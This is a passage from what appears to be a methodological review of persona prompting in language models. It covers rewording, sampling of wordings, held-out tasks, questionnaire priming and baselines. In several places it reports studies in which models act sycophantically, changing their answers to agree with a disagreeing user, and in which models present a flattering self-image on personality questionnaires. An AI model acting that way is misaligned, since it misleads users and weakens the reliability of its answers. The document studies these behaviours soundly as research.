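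The researchers reversed the sign for neuroticism because a low score is desirable. On ordinary rating scales, the effect was large in all nine models. It was much smaller when the model had to compare two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, though the scores still largely followed the personas. This shows that models can fake a good impression on request, but not how much they do so when told to be honest.

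An experimenter who uses a questionnaire as a manipulation check could adopt the paired format. It matters most for flattering personas, because a "warm and cooperative" persona and an attempt to look good both raise agreeableness scores. An unflattering persona avoids this confusion. Serapio-García and colleagues got near-minimum agreeableness scores from GPT-4o with their least agreeable prompt, and those scores can't come from trying to make a good impression.

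## Whether the effect survives rewording

An experimenter can reword a persona in two ways. A paraphrase keeps the cues, the words that point to a particular choice. For example, "You have a warm manner and a cooperative nature" paraphrases "You are warm and cooperative" but still contains "cooperative". A cue-free description conveys the trait without such words, as in "You remember birthdays, and when a friend is late you assume there was a good reason".

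An effect that survives paraphrasing doesn't depend on the exact wording of one sentence, but all four explanations predict that. If the effect disappears, the model was reacting to something incidental, such as word order, and the change doesn't count as a trait effect. An effect that survives the removal of cues is evidence against only the instruction view. An effect that disappears along with the cues is the hardest result to interpret. The instruction view predicts this, but it would also happen if the new text no longer conveyed the trait. Experimenters therefore need evidence that the new text still conveys the trait, such as ratings from people who haven't seen the original.

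### One investigation, three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava removed cues from two personas in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They first built three text games in which the player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and the same four types of action (reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around). The games differ only in their story and, slightly, in the number of characters and documents.

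Each of the ten personas describes a learning style in about 80 words, with a short reminder at every stage. One persona "Learns best by doing and testing", while another "Focuses on overall concepts and patterns". Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B each played seven versions of each game three times with every persona, for 1,890 sessions in all.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. In all three models, the computer fault led to the most reading, the outbreak to the most talking and the theft to the most testing. For example, talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the outbreak game and 6% in the computer-fault game.

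This does not mean that the personas were weak, since they explained as much as 64% of the variance within a single story. The ratio would also have been different with more similar stories or more extreme personas. Even talkative people are quieter in a library than at a party, so a trait should move behaviour in the same direction in each story, relative to what is normal for that story.

Wang and colleagues measure this with a consistency index. They describe each persona's play by 16 features, such as the share of actions spent talking, and convert each feature to a z-score:

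z = (persona's average in the story − average of all personas in the story) / standard deviation in the story

They then correlate the persona's 16 z-scores in one story with its z-scores in another, and average the three possible pairs of stories:

consistency index = (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃) / 3

A persona scores close to 1 if it makes the model talk more and move less than the other personas do in every story, and around 0 or below if its distinctive behaviour changes from story to story. When the researchers randomly shuffled the persona labels, 95% of the scores fell below .33, so .33 serves as the threshold for chance.

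The most consistent persona was a sociable one that "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". It averaged .44 across the models, mainly because Llama scored .80, while GPT-4o scored .22 and gpt-oss-120B scored .29. The persona that focuses on the big picture averaged −.13.

The researchers also trained a program to recognise personas in one story and tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The program may have failed because the stories differ so much, so this result is not strong evidence that the persona effects disappeared. After training on the computer game, it labelled 97% of outbreak sessions as the sociable persona, probably because every persona talks more during an outbreak. The consistency index avoids this problem by comparing personas within each story.

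### Taking out "conversation" and "discussion"

Wang and colleagues attribute consistency across stories to "behavioural anchors", parts of a description that correspond directly to an available action. For example, a preference for conversation corresponds to talking, but a focus on the big picture doesn't correspond to any one action. To test this, they rewrote the sociable persona without "conversation" and "discussion" and ran 63 sessions of each version with GPT-4o. The index fell from .22 to .01. They then removed the action words from a persona that likes to cover every source once, and its index fell from .862 to .370.

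They conclude that anchors cause consistency. The experiment shows that the wording mattered, but there are several reasons to doubt that the missing cues explain the whole drop.

The new version of the sociable persona is very hard to read. It "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" and favours "intersubjective knowledge construction". The rewrite therefore removed the cues and made the text obscure at the same time, and a model might respond less to obscure text whatever it describes. Four versions would separate the two changes:

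| | Names the action | Does not name the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Likes to learn through conversation" | "Likes to know what other people think" |
| Obscure | "Favours conversation as a mode of epistemic exchange" | "Values dialogic sense-making" |

If the effect also disappeared with the plain version without the word "conversation", the missing word would be the likely cause. If it disappeared with the obscure version even when "conversation" was included, the obscure style would be at least partly responsible.

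The rewrite also removed an explicit instruction about what to do first. At every stage, the original prompt included the reminder "Start with conversations to get oriented", which the rewrite replaced with "Initiate through collaborative sense-making". Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had been following the old reminder. That would support the instruction view for this prompt, but it wouldn't show what happens when a persona only describes someone.

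The index also started at only .22, below the chance threshold of .33, so the sociable persona may never have been consistent in GPT-4o. The study describes the change as a 95% drop, which sounds large because the starting value was so small. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −.38 to −.04, so the index probably did drop, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. Most of the drop came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the theft, where the correlation fell from .76 to .22. Llama would have been a better model for this test because its index started at .80.

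The second persona started with a higher index, .862. Without the action words, its index remained slightly above the chance threshold, which suggests that they were not the only source of consistency. But the study also reports an index of about 0 for the same persona in GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the starting value. This result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The amount of talking is easier to interpret than the index. With the original sociable persona, GPT-4o talked more than the average persona in all three stories, by .31, .88 and .72 standard deviations. With the rewritten persona, the differences were .12, .34 and .15, on average about a third as large. What remained could come from general sociability or from cues the rewrite left in, such as "collaborative" and "dialogic".

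### Whether action words predict consistency

If action words make a persona consistent, personas with more of them should probably be easier to recognise across stories. Wang and colleagues counted these words and found correlations of .38 to .55 with recognition, none statistically significant. With only ten personas, a correlation has to exceed about .6 to be significant, so this result neither confirms the explanation nor rules it out.

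The persona that covers every source shows why a plain count of action words can mislead. It has four action words but ranked ninth for consistency. Its words point to every type of action, so they don't favour any of them. As with word overlap between a persona and a set of answer options, a cue matters when it favours one option over the others.

The persona that skims for key points ranked second, even though the researchers counted no action words in it. But its description says it prefers to "move on", and its reminder tells the model to "move efficiently". The researchers left "move" off their list of action words, although it is one of the four actions in the game.

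The study also reports that the number of anchors explains 65% of the variation in the index. In that analysis, an anchor is a feature of behaviour, rather than a word, that stays on the same side of the average in all three stories. Since the index measures nearly the same thing, a strong relationship was almost guaranteed.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the personas with explicit orders to make at least 60% of actions a given type. The orders increased that type of action in eight of nine combinations of order and story, but the share of actions of the ordered type still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. An experimenter therefore can't tell from inconsistency across stories whether the model was following an instruction.

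Results from the board game Ludo give the anchor explanation some support. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), most personas had weak and unreliable effects on play. The "greedy" persona had the strongest effects overall, probably because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home. But the highest single score came from an "aggressive" persona in one model, so a vaguer style can also have a strong effect. When told to play safely, another model, Haiku, captured pieces instead of moving to safety more often, 88% of the time rather than 66%.

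### Changing the prompt around the trait

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied rewording that keeps the cues. They measured the effects of 57 attributes, ranging from age and country to tolerance for risk, using 287 short statements such as "You accept moderate risk." Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose between two answers, A and B, to questions about opinions, decisions and social situations. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the change in the log odds of answer A:

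effect = ln(P(A) / P(B)) with one statement − ln(P(A) / P(B)) with another

If the probability of A is .73 with one statement and .50 with the other, the effect is about 1.

The main analysis compares each model before and after later stages of its training. For each attribute and type of question, the researchers calculated the factor by which training changed the effect. For example, training might double the effect of risk tolerance and halve the effect of gender. They then reworded the prompt, replacing "Persona" with "Profile of the respondent" and asking the model for the respondent's choice rather than its own.

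One can predict the effects of training under the new wording either by reusing the old multipliers, with a single adjustment for overall strength, or by refitting them using answers to the reworded prompt. If rewording had only scaled every effect by the same factor, both methods would do equally well on new questions.

Refitting did better in all six pairs of models tested. The advantage ranged from 0.81 points in Qwen3 to 3.91 in OLMo-3. A point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects. In OLMo-3, Tülu and Llama-3.1, reusing the old pattern was worse than applying one multiplier to every attribute. The relative influence of the attributes had therefore changed, even though the prompt still stated the attributes.

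These losses are consistent but small. Zhou and colleagues also ran a simpler test on six fully trained models, using the effects measured with the old wording to predict those measured with the new wording. In five models, the old effects accounted for 69% to 81% of the squared size of the new ones. In Qwen3 they accounted for only 28%, but multiplying them all by the same number raised this to 81%. Most of the effect therefore survived in every model, although its strength changed a great deal in Qwen3. The trait view predicts this result, but so does the instruction view, because the cues remained after rewording.

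The reworded prompt also changed the task from making a choice to predicting someone else's. This is probably not the main reason for the losses. In a separate check on OLMo-3 and Tülu, prompts with the same perspective predicted one another no better than prompts with different perspectives.

The study also shows how a correlation can hide the effect of rewording. When the researchers changed both the wording and the worked examples in the prompt, the old and new multipliers correlated .97 to .99 without subtracting their averages, but only .15 to .63 after subtracting them. Suppose two attributes have multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 with one wording, and 0.9 and 1.1 with another. The correlation without subtracting the averages is .98, even though the difference between the attributes has reversed. An experimenter who wants to know whether agreeableness still matters more than openness needs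 to subtract the averages first.

Longer descriptions may change persona effects much more. When the researchers placed a trait statement inside a full character profile, its effect shrank to between 2% and 10% of its size in isolation. They measured this in models that had not yet gone through the later training, and the effects were small enough for rounding in the calculations to matter. Still, the drop is a reason to be careful about applying results from a one-sentence persona to an agent with several pages of instructions.

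### Rewording the questionnaire

Rewording can also affect the outcome measure. As described earlier, rewriting questionnaire items in a way that hides their purpose can weaken the trait structure in a model's answers. Even rephrasing that leaves the purpose clear can change the answers.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a framework called PERSIST to test whether rewording personality questionnaires changes models' answers. They wrote 100 paraphrases of every item in two questionnaires and also presented the items in 250 random orders. Reordering the items alone changed the answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

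Paraphrasing made answers significantly more variable than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller models, perhaps because their answers already varied so much with the order. Personas didn't reliably make answers less variable. A Buddhist monk persona did, but a persona with schizophrenia made them more variable.

Tosato and colleagues reworded questions rather than personas and measured only self-reports, so their results don't show how stable a persona's effect on behaviour would be. The results do show a weakness in manipulation checks that use one version of a questionnaire. For these tests, they set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output, so repeating the same questionnaire 250 times would have given almost identical answers and made the measurement look far more reliable than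 it was.

Further training may make answers more consistent. Rajput and colleagues trained models on about 2,100 personal essays labelled with their writers' Big Five traits. The models then answered a questionnaire as each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits, responding with numbers, phrases or letters. Training reduced the variance of the answers by roughly 15% to 33%, which the researchers interpret as greater reliability.

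Lower variance is doubtful evidence of stability because the variance was calculated across the 32 personalities. A model that plays different personalities well should give different answers for each, so lower variance may mean the model had become less responsive to the persona. A better sign of stability is that the three answer formats gave more similar variances after training on the essays. In GPT-3.5, the gap between the highest and lowest variance fell from .29 to .07. The gap also narrowed in two of the other three models for which the study reports these figures.

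Greater stability did not make the personalities more accurate. The trained models reproduced all five traits in at most 3 of the 32 cases, where chance would give 1, and Gemma-7B already did so in 3 cases before training. Stability across wordings is necessary for a trait effect but doesn't establish one, since a model that answered "agree" to everything would be perfectly stable.

### Why wordings are a sample

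Most persona experiments use one description of each trait and draw a conclusion about the trait. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a similar habit in language research, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces his illustration to an earlier thought experiment by Coleman, in which two experimenters draw different random samples of nouns and verbs. Suppose they want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. One might find that nouns are faster and the other that verbs are, because each happened to draw some unusually easy words. Testing more readers would make both results more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

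In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of at least 50%.

"You are warm and cooperative" is likewise only one of many ways to describe an agreeable person. Suppose an experimenter samples W wordings and runs n trials with each. The variance of the average cooperation rate is:

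variance = σ_w² / W + σ_t² / (W × n)

Here σ_w² is the variance between the wordings' true cooperation rates, and σ_t² is the variance between trials with the same wording. Increasing n reduces only the second term, so with one wording the first term stays at σ_w² however many trials the experimenter runs.

Suppose agreeable personas cooperate 85% of the time on average, and the standard deviation between wordings is 10 percentage points. Then σ_w² is .01 and σ_t² is about .12. The standard error, the square root of the variance of the experimenter's average, measures how far that average is likely to be from the true average for all such wordings.

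| Wordings | Trials per wording | Total trials | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.4 |

With one wording, increasing the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 100 trials over 20 wordings cuts it by more than half. An experimenter who ran 10,000 trials with one wording and ignored the variation between wordings would report a standard error of about 0.3 points, when the true figure is 10.

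Using 100 wordings once each gives a slightly smaller error than using 20 wordings five times each, but the experimenter can't tell how much the results vary between wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single output per prompt mixes differences between prompts with the model's own randomness. Repeating each wording a few times lets the experimenter separate the two.

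In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) gave models 500 daily to-do lists and let them choose the order of the tasks. They used a single sentence for each direction of each trait, such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public." One outcome was how much the model rearranged the list, from 0 (no changes) to 1 (the most). GPT-4o averaged .62 (SD = .11) with the agreeable sentence and .66 (SD = .12) with the disagreeable one.

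Over 500 lists, the standard error of this difference is about .007, so the difference of .04 appears highly significant. But if other sentences describing the same traits varied with a standard deviation of only .03, the choice of sentences alone would add a standard error of √(.03² + .03²), or .042. The result would then be evidence about these two sentences but very little evidence about agreeableness. Having any persona at all had a much larger effect. Newsham and Prince compared each persona with a version without one, which averaged only .25, and differences that large are much less likely to come from the choice of sentence.

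### Analysing a sample of wordings

The usual remedy, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes, is a mixed-effects model. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, it could take this form:

log odds of cooperation = a + b × persona + u_w

The experimenter wants to estimate b, the average effect of the persona. The variable "persona" is 1 for the trait prompt and 0 for the comparison prompt. The term u_w lets each wording's cooperation rate differ from the average, so the uncertainty in b depends on the number of wordings as well as the number of trials.

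*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses a related method to separate the effects of personas from those of their wording. It examines decisions on 1,000 complaints, using 36 personas, two independent sets of rewrites and six orders of the answer options. The persona effects common to both sets accounted for only 1.58% of the variation in scores for the same complaint. The personas changed how the complaints were written rather than who the deciding model was told to be, so a persona prompt might well have a larger effect. The design would work equally well for persona prompts if two people independently wrote descriptions of every trait.

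Choosing one good wording in advance is unlikely to adequately replace testing several. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of prompts that ask models to grade answers, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb. None of them reliably predicted how well different models' grades agreed.

Variants can take very little work to produce. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes personas with several sentences, such as "You are honest in your interactions", and changes their order to see how much the model's payouts vary in a game about sharing money. But reordering preserves every cue, so it captures only part of the variation between possible descriptions.

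A large sample of wordings doesn't remove lexical leakage either. If all 20 descriptions contain "cooperative", averaging over them gives a precise estimate of an effect that may depend on that word. The experimenter therefore needs one sample of descriptions with the cue and another without it. Suppose cooperation is 50% without a persona, 85% with the first sample and 65% with the second. If raters judge the two samples equally easy to read and the people they describe equally agreeable, the cue accounts for about 20 of the 35 extra points, and the other 15 don't depend on it.

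## Whether the effect reaches tasks the description does not resemble

An experimenter can keep the persona's wording fixed and change the task. A held-out task is one that played no part in writing the persona and shares no cues with it. Machine-learning researchers similarly test a program on examples kept out of its training, because it may have memorised the training examples. A persona that says "cooperative" will probably make a model choose a move called "cooperate" more often, so testing whether anything more general has changed requires a task without such a move.

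### How far a task is from the text

Distance is a matter of degree. For the persona "You are warm and cooperative", three grades are enough for most purposes.

| Distance | Example | What could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | A prisoner's dilemma with a move called "cooperate" | Any of the four explanations |
| Same domain | Dividing credit for a shared report, with no option labelled cooperative | A trait, a stereotype, recognition of the experiment, or an instruction that the model reads broadly |
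| Theoretical link only | Turning fewer cards in a game played alone, because agreeable people tend to take fewer risks | A trait, a stereotype or, less plausibly, a model that recognises the test and knows the research |

A task counts as distant if it has little in common with the persona's text, even if it is central to the trait. Sharing credit, for example, is central to agreeableness but fairly distant from a persona description that mentions only remembering birthdays.

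Tasks that don't resemble the description have two drawbacks. The experimenter needs a reason to expect a particular change, usually from research on people, and has to state the prediction beforehand, because almost any result can be made to fit a trait afterwards. The expected effect also gets smaller as the tasks become less like the description, even if the trait is real. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 25 independent runs per condition, while a difference of 0.2 takes about 390.

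### An agreeable persona and a user who disagrees

Han and colleagues (ICML 2026) used tasks that bear little resemblance to the persona descriptions. Each of their agreeable personas combined "agreeable" with two of "supportive", "compassionate", "cooperative" and "empathetic". They put these words into three frames, such as "You are a character who is..." and "Adopt the identity of...". In the comparison runs, the prompt was empty or contained only "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions".

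The task was the sycophancy test described earlier, in which a user disagrees with the model's yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma. The persona's wording doesn't specify whether to change the answer, but research on people links agreeableness with going along with others.

In the example the researchers highlight, the regression coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = .67). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.17, so the study could have missed an effect of up to about 0.17. For small effects, such a coefficient is roughly the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. If agreeableness correlated .20 with sycophancy in people, someone one standard deviation more agreeable would be, on average, 0.20 standard deviations more sycophantic. The result narrowly excludes an effect of that size if the persona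 is equivalent to a one-standard-deviation increase in human agreeableness.

The coefficient for sycophancy reached 0.32 in at least one frame, which would be a respectable effect in people, so we can't conclude that the persona did nothing. In their conference summary, Han and colleagues write that personas have a "much weaker effect" on what a model does than on how it describes itself, which fits these numbers well.

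The self-regulation persona used words such as "disciplined", "persistent" and "goal-oriented". Its coefficients were 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for the number of cards turned in the Columbia Card Task, where none was significant. The researchers expected fewer cards, because people with more self-control take fewer risks. But the prompt also included an instruction to maximise points. A goal-oriented player would aim for the best number of cards, which we worked out earlier as six in one version of the game and 23 in another. The persona could have made some models turn more cards and others fewer, leaving the average unchanged, so distance from the best number would have been a better measure.

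This persona's effect on self-reports was not limited to self-regulation either. Its coefficient was larger for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation, and negative for agreeableness and openness. Han and colleagues conclude that the persona lowered both of the latter traits. However, the regression included all six trait scores together, so a negative coefficient may only mean that agreeableness was lower than expected for a model reporting such high conscientiousness.

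### Self-reports and behaviour without a persona

Han and colleagues also examined whether the models' ordinary self-reports predicted their behaviour. They ran each of the 12 models under 27 combinations of neutral prompt, temperature and random seed, and added measures of stereotyping and two kinds of honesty. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

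A rate of 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so self-reports and behaviour were probably related, but not in the way they are in humans. Larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern. Counting all links, significant or not, 82% ran in the human direction in Qwen3 235B, compared with 43% to 50% in the small Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3 was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50%.

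This is a weak test of traits, because a model's scores varied only with sampling and with prompts that had nothing to do with personality. Kocielnik and colleagues later measured how well scores reproduce under the same kind of variation. When they ran a model twice with the same settings in separate conversations, its Big Five scores from the two runs correlated only .01 to .10, so such scores are unlikely to predict other behavior.

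### Asking about the behaviour itself

In a June 2026 follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a more specific questionnaire would work better. They drew on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on intentions formed from their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. A typical item for the card game was "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", whereas the Big Five items covered general qualities such as being talkative.

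The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks, giving the questionnaire either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The last column of the table shows how well task behaviour correlated between the two arrangements.

| Task | Questionnaire used | r, same conversation | r, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
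| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the correlation averaged .40 over the first three tasks. No Big Five trait had a correlation above .07 on any of those tasks. Across all four tasks, only 3 of 88 correlations with Big Five traits were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

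The intention items name the strategy that the researchers then measure, so they belong in the "same words" row. The .40 correlation shows that models often carry out a policy they have just endorsed, which does not establish that they have a trait. Half of the questionnaires asked about one policy and half about its opposite, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between the two wordings. The size of the shift in a model's stated intention between wordings predicted the size of the shift in its behaviour in the card game (r = .46), but not for sycophancy (r = −.02).

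When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between them held up best for confidence and implicit bias. For bias, the link was opposite to what a model's answers would suggest: it gave more stereotyped associations in the runs where it endorsed unbiased categorisation more strongly. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation over all tasks. In Qwen3 235B, the most human-like model in Han and colleagues' study, the correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

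Big Five questionnaires may be too coarse for this purpose, as Kocielnik and colleagues suggest, but that can't be the whole explanation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire built around how models behave, and its scores still barely correlated with human ratings of what the models did. For one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but .18 with ratings by people. An experimenter who has a model grade the held-out task could therefore find agreement that human raters would not. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists further gaps between self-report and behavior, such as the one between the morality that models endorse and their moral choices. Researchers who steer a model's activations report a similar gap.

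### What the character descriptions changed

Personas made these models' self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not link them to behaviour. Consistency improved most for openness, where the correlation between scores from separate conversations rose from .01 without personas to .61 with them. With personas, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell from .53 to .38 for confidence and rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy.

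This result is limited evidence about personality prompts, because the 30 personas were short descriptions such as "A TV show set designer" and "A former Olympic discus thrower", and few of them mention a trait. A discus thrower has no obvious reason to defer to a user more than a set designer does. There is also a hint of an effect about as large as the one seen in humans. With personas, openness correlated .21 with the number of cards turned in the same conversation, up from .06, although the increase was not significant in the main analysis.

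### How a questionnaire leaks into the task

The collapse for sycophancy suggests that the questionnaire had been changing the behaviour. A language model generates each answer from everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If it has just rated "I intend to follow independent judgement" highly, that rating is part of its input when it responds to the dilemma. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming. Here it is another form of lexical leakage, because the questionnaire supplies cues that the persona left out.

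Kocielnik and colleagues' averages show how strong it can be.

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Cards turned | Answers changed to match the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 55% |
| Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |
| Items about a cautious or independent policy | 8.1 | 0% |
| Items about a gain-seeking or deferential policy | 18.9 | 43% |

The Big Five questionnaire doesn't mention cards or moral dilemmas, yet it raised risk-taking by almost half and cut deference by more than two-thirds. Even after answering the items about deferring, the models deferred less than they did with no questionnaire. Perhaps answering any questions about itself makes a model stick to its own view. A questionnaire about cooking would help show whether the personality content matters. Implicit bias hardly changed, so priming does not affect every task.

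In a persona experiment, a manipulation check can spoil a held-out task that follows it in the same conversation. Suppose "You are warm" leads the model to agree that it "likes to cooperate with others", and the model then divides credit for a report. The check has introduced the idea of cooperation, which the persona description didn't mention, and this could influence how the model divides the credit. Putting the check after the task, or in a separate conversation, avoids the problem.

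### Studies in which the effect did spread

Some personas have had large effects on tasks that seem distant from their descriptions. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the personas that scored higher on agreeableness were also more sycophantic. The correlation reached .87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

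However, these persona descriptions closely resembled the behavior being measured. They ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators and included each character's communication style. A model could produce a confrontational critic's response to "Don't you agree?" without relying on a general trait. The correlation is also not comparable with the human .20, because averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the noise.

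The study also offers a possible explanation for Han and colleagues' null result, which is that the effect of being agreeable and the effect of having any persona may have partly cancelled out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average sycophancy score was .36 without a persona and .05 with one, and 99.3% of the personas put it clearly below the default. An agreeable persona would score higher than a disagreeable one but lower than no persona, and Han and colleagues compared it only with no persona. Qwen2.5 7B, which both studies tested, shows a milder version of the pattern (.40 without a persona, .32 with one).

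*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* reports effects on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness and ethics, which look much less like a personality description. Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered three models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. But that prompt described the model as "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely careless", and careless answers to test questions are usually wrong.

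Prompting for high extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and 9.4 in Llama 3 70B, with little change in general knowledge. This result is harder to attribute to wording, because a word like "talkative" does not indicate which answer to pick. The drop could reflect a trait, or a stereotype that extraverts talk without checking the facts. It could also be specific to the prompt, since the study used only one wording for each trait level.

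### What a null result shows

If a persona has no effect on a distant task, the instruction view gains some support, but how much depends on what a real trait would have done there. Broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, as noted earlier, but they predict averages over many acts much better. If a trait correlates r with each of k behaviours, and those behaviours correlate ρ with one another on average, its correlation with their average is:

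r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a trait correlates .20 with each behaviour (r) and the behaviours share nothing except the trait. Any two behaviours then correlate .20², or .04 (ρ), and the trait correlates .67 with the average of 20 behaviours. An experimenter who tests one distant behaviour per persona, as Han and colleagues did, could easily miss a trait that would be obvious across 20.

The task may also be a poor test of the trait. A compassionate person might refuse to change a moral judgement because someone in the dilemma would get hurt. Research in humans on agreeableness and sycophancy mostly concerns flattery and getting on with others, which is different from reversing a yes-or-no answer about right and wrong.

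Safety training could also explain a null result. If developers have trained a model to give the same kind of answer in almost any context, no persona will change it. This is plausible for implicit bias, where the behaviour correlated .98 between arrangements. It is a poor explanation for sycophancy or risk-taking, since a questionnaire was enough to change both substantially. Han and colleagues' study also tested four of the models in that experiment, so those models' behaviour on these tasks was not fixed.

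An experimenter can check whether a prompt can change the behaviour a task measures by adding a condition with a direct order, such as "Change your answer if the user disagrees". If the order has no effect, the task can't be used to test the persona. If the order works and the persona doesn't, the persona has failed to change a behaviour that a prompt can change. A null result from 20 tasks that pass this check would be strong evidence against a trait.

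## Whether unrelated choices stay put, and what to use as a baseline

When a model given a persona behaves more warmly in twenty tasks, it may have acquired a trait, or the persona may have changed its answers to almost everything. To tell these apart, experimenters need a set of choices that the trait should not affect, such as answers to arithmetic problems, and a baseline prompt to compare with the persona.

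The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a model cooperates in 85 of 100 games with a warm persona, 50 with no persona, 60 when the prompt gives only a name, 65 with a neutral persona and 20 with a cold one. The effect of warmth is then 35 games compared with no persona, 25 compared with the name alone, 20 compared with the neutral persona and 65 compared with the cold one.

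### What each baseline removes

| Baseline | Confound it removes | Confound it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The model's usual tendency in the task | The effect of having any persona, and of a longer prompt |
| A bare name | Part of the effect of having an identity | Length, and whatever the model associates with the name |
| A neutral persona of equal length | Having a persona, its length and its format | Unintended hints in the filler |
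| The opposite trait | The same, plus any effect of mentioning the trait's subject | Which of the two descriptions moved the model |
| An irrelevant trait | The effect of having some definite trait | Any link between that trait and the choice |

None of these baselines removes lexical leakage. If the persona contains the word "cooperative", the first three baselines and the irrelevant trait lack it, and the opposite trait probably contains "uncooperative".

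Having any persona can matter more than its content. Personas of every kind made one model less sycophantic, and two opposite personas both reduced refusals in another. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that the odds of a model meeting a given constraint on its answer were about one-eighth as high with a persona as without one. Persona answers were also longer, but adjusting for length barely changed the odds ratio (from .124 to .127).

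*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with known answers, adding only a name ("Your name is Gustavo") or a favourite colour. These additions significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points.

Those percentages are probably somewhat high, because the measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. With six independent colours and no real effect, an uncorrected test would find at least one significant drop in about 14% of tasks. Chance could therefore explain the lowest figure but not the highest. A separate regression found that irrelevant personas reduced accuracy on average. An experimenter who uses names should therefore use many of them.

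Removing a trait from a long prompt usually shortens it. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) deleted the psychological profile of simulated help-seekers and left every biographical detail unchanged. This is a better baseline than using no persona, but it cut the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723.

Length-matched text avoids that problem but can have its own effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared facts about a character with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. On the study's main measure of how the role affected Llama 3.3 70B, the character's facts scored 0.88 and two sets of neutral facts scored 0.33 and 0.36. With an empty prompt as the baseline, the whole 0.88 would have looked like an effect of the character.

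The filler needs checking too. *PsyAgent* (2026) matched prompt lengths to within three tokens (short chunks of text) on average by substituting material that did not fit the profile, but warns that such material may contradict the rest of the prompt. Another option is to keep the content but shorten it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) added only one to three words to a request, such as "simple" for a beginner. GPT-5.1's win rate against a smaller model was 6% with a neutral rewording, 16% with the added words, and 77% with the full user profile.

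An opposite trait can seem to have no effect because the baseline profile already includes it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compared a cautious persona with a baseline profile that already described someone who "prefers low-risk, safe options". In six open models, the cautious persona changed the probability of a bold colour choice by at most 2 percentage points. After the researchers deleted the profile's two cautious clauses, the cautious persona lowered that probability by 10 to 46 points.

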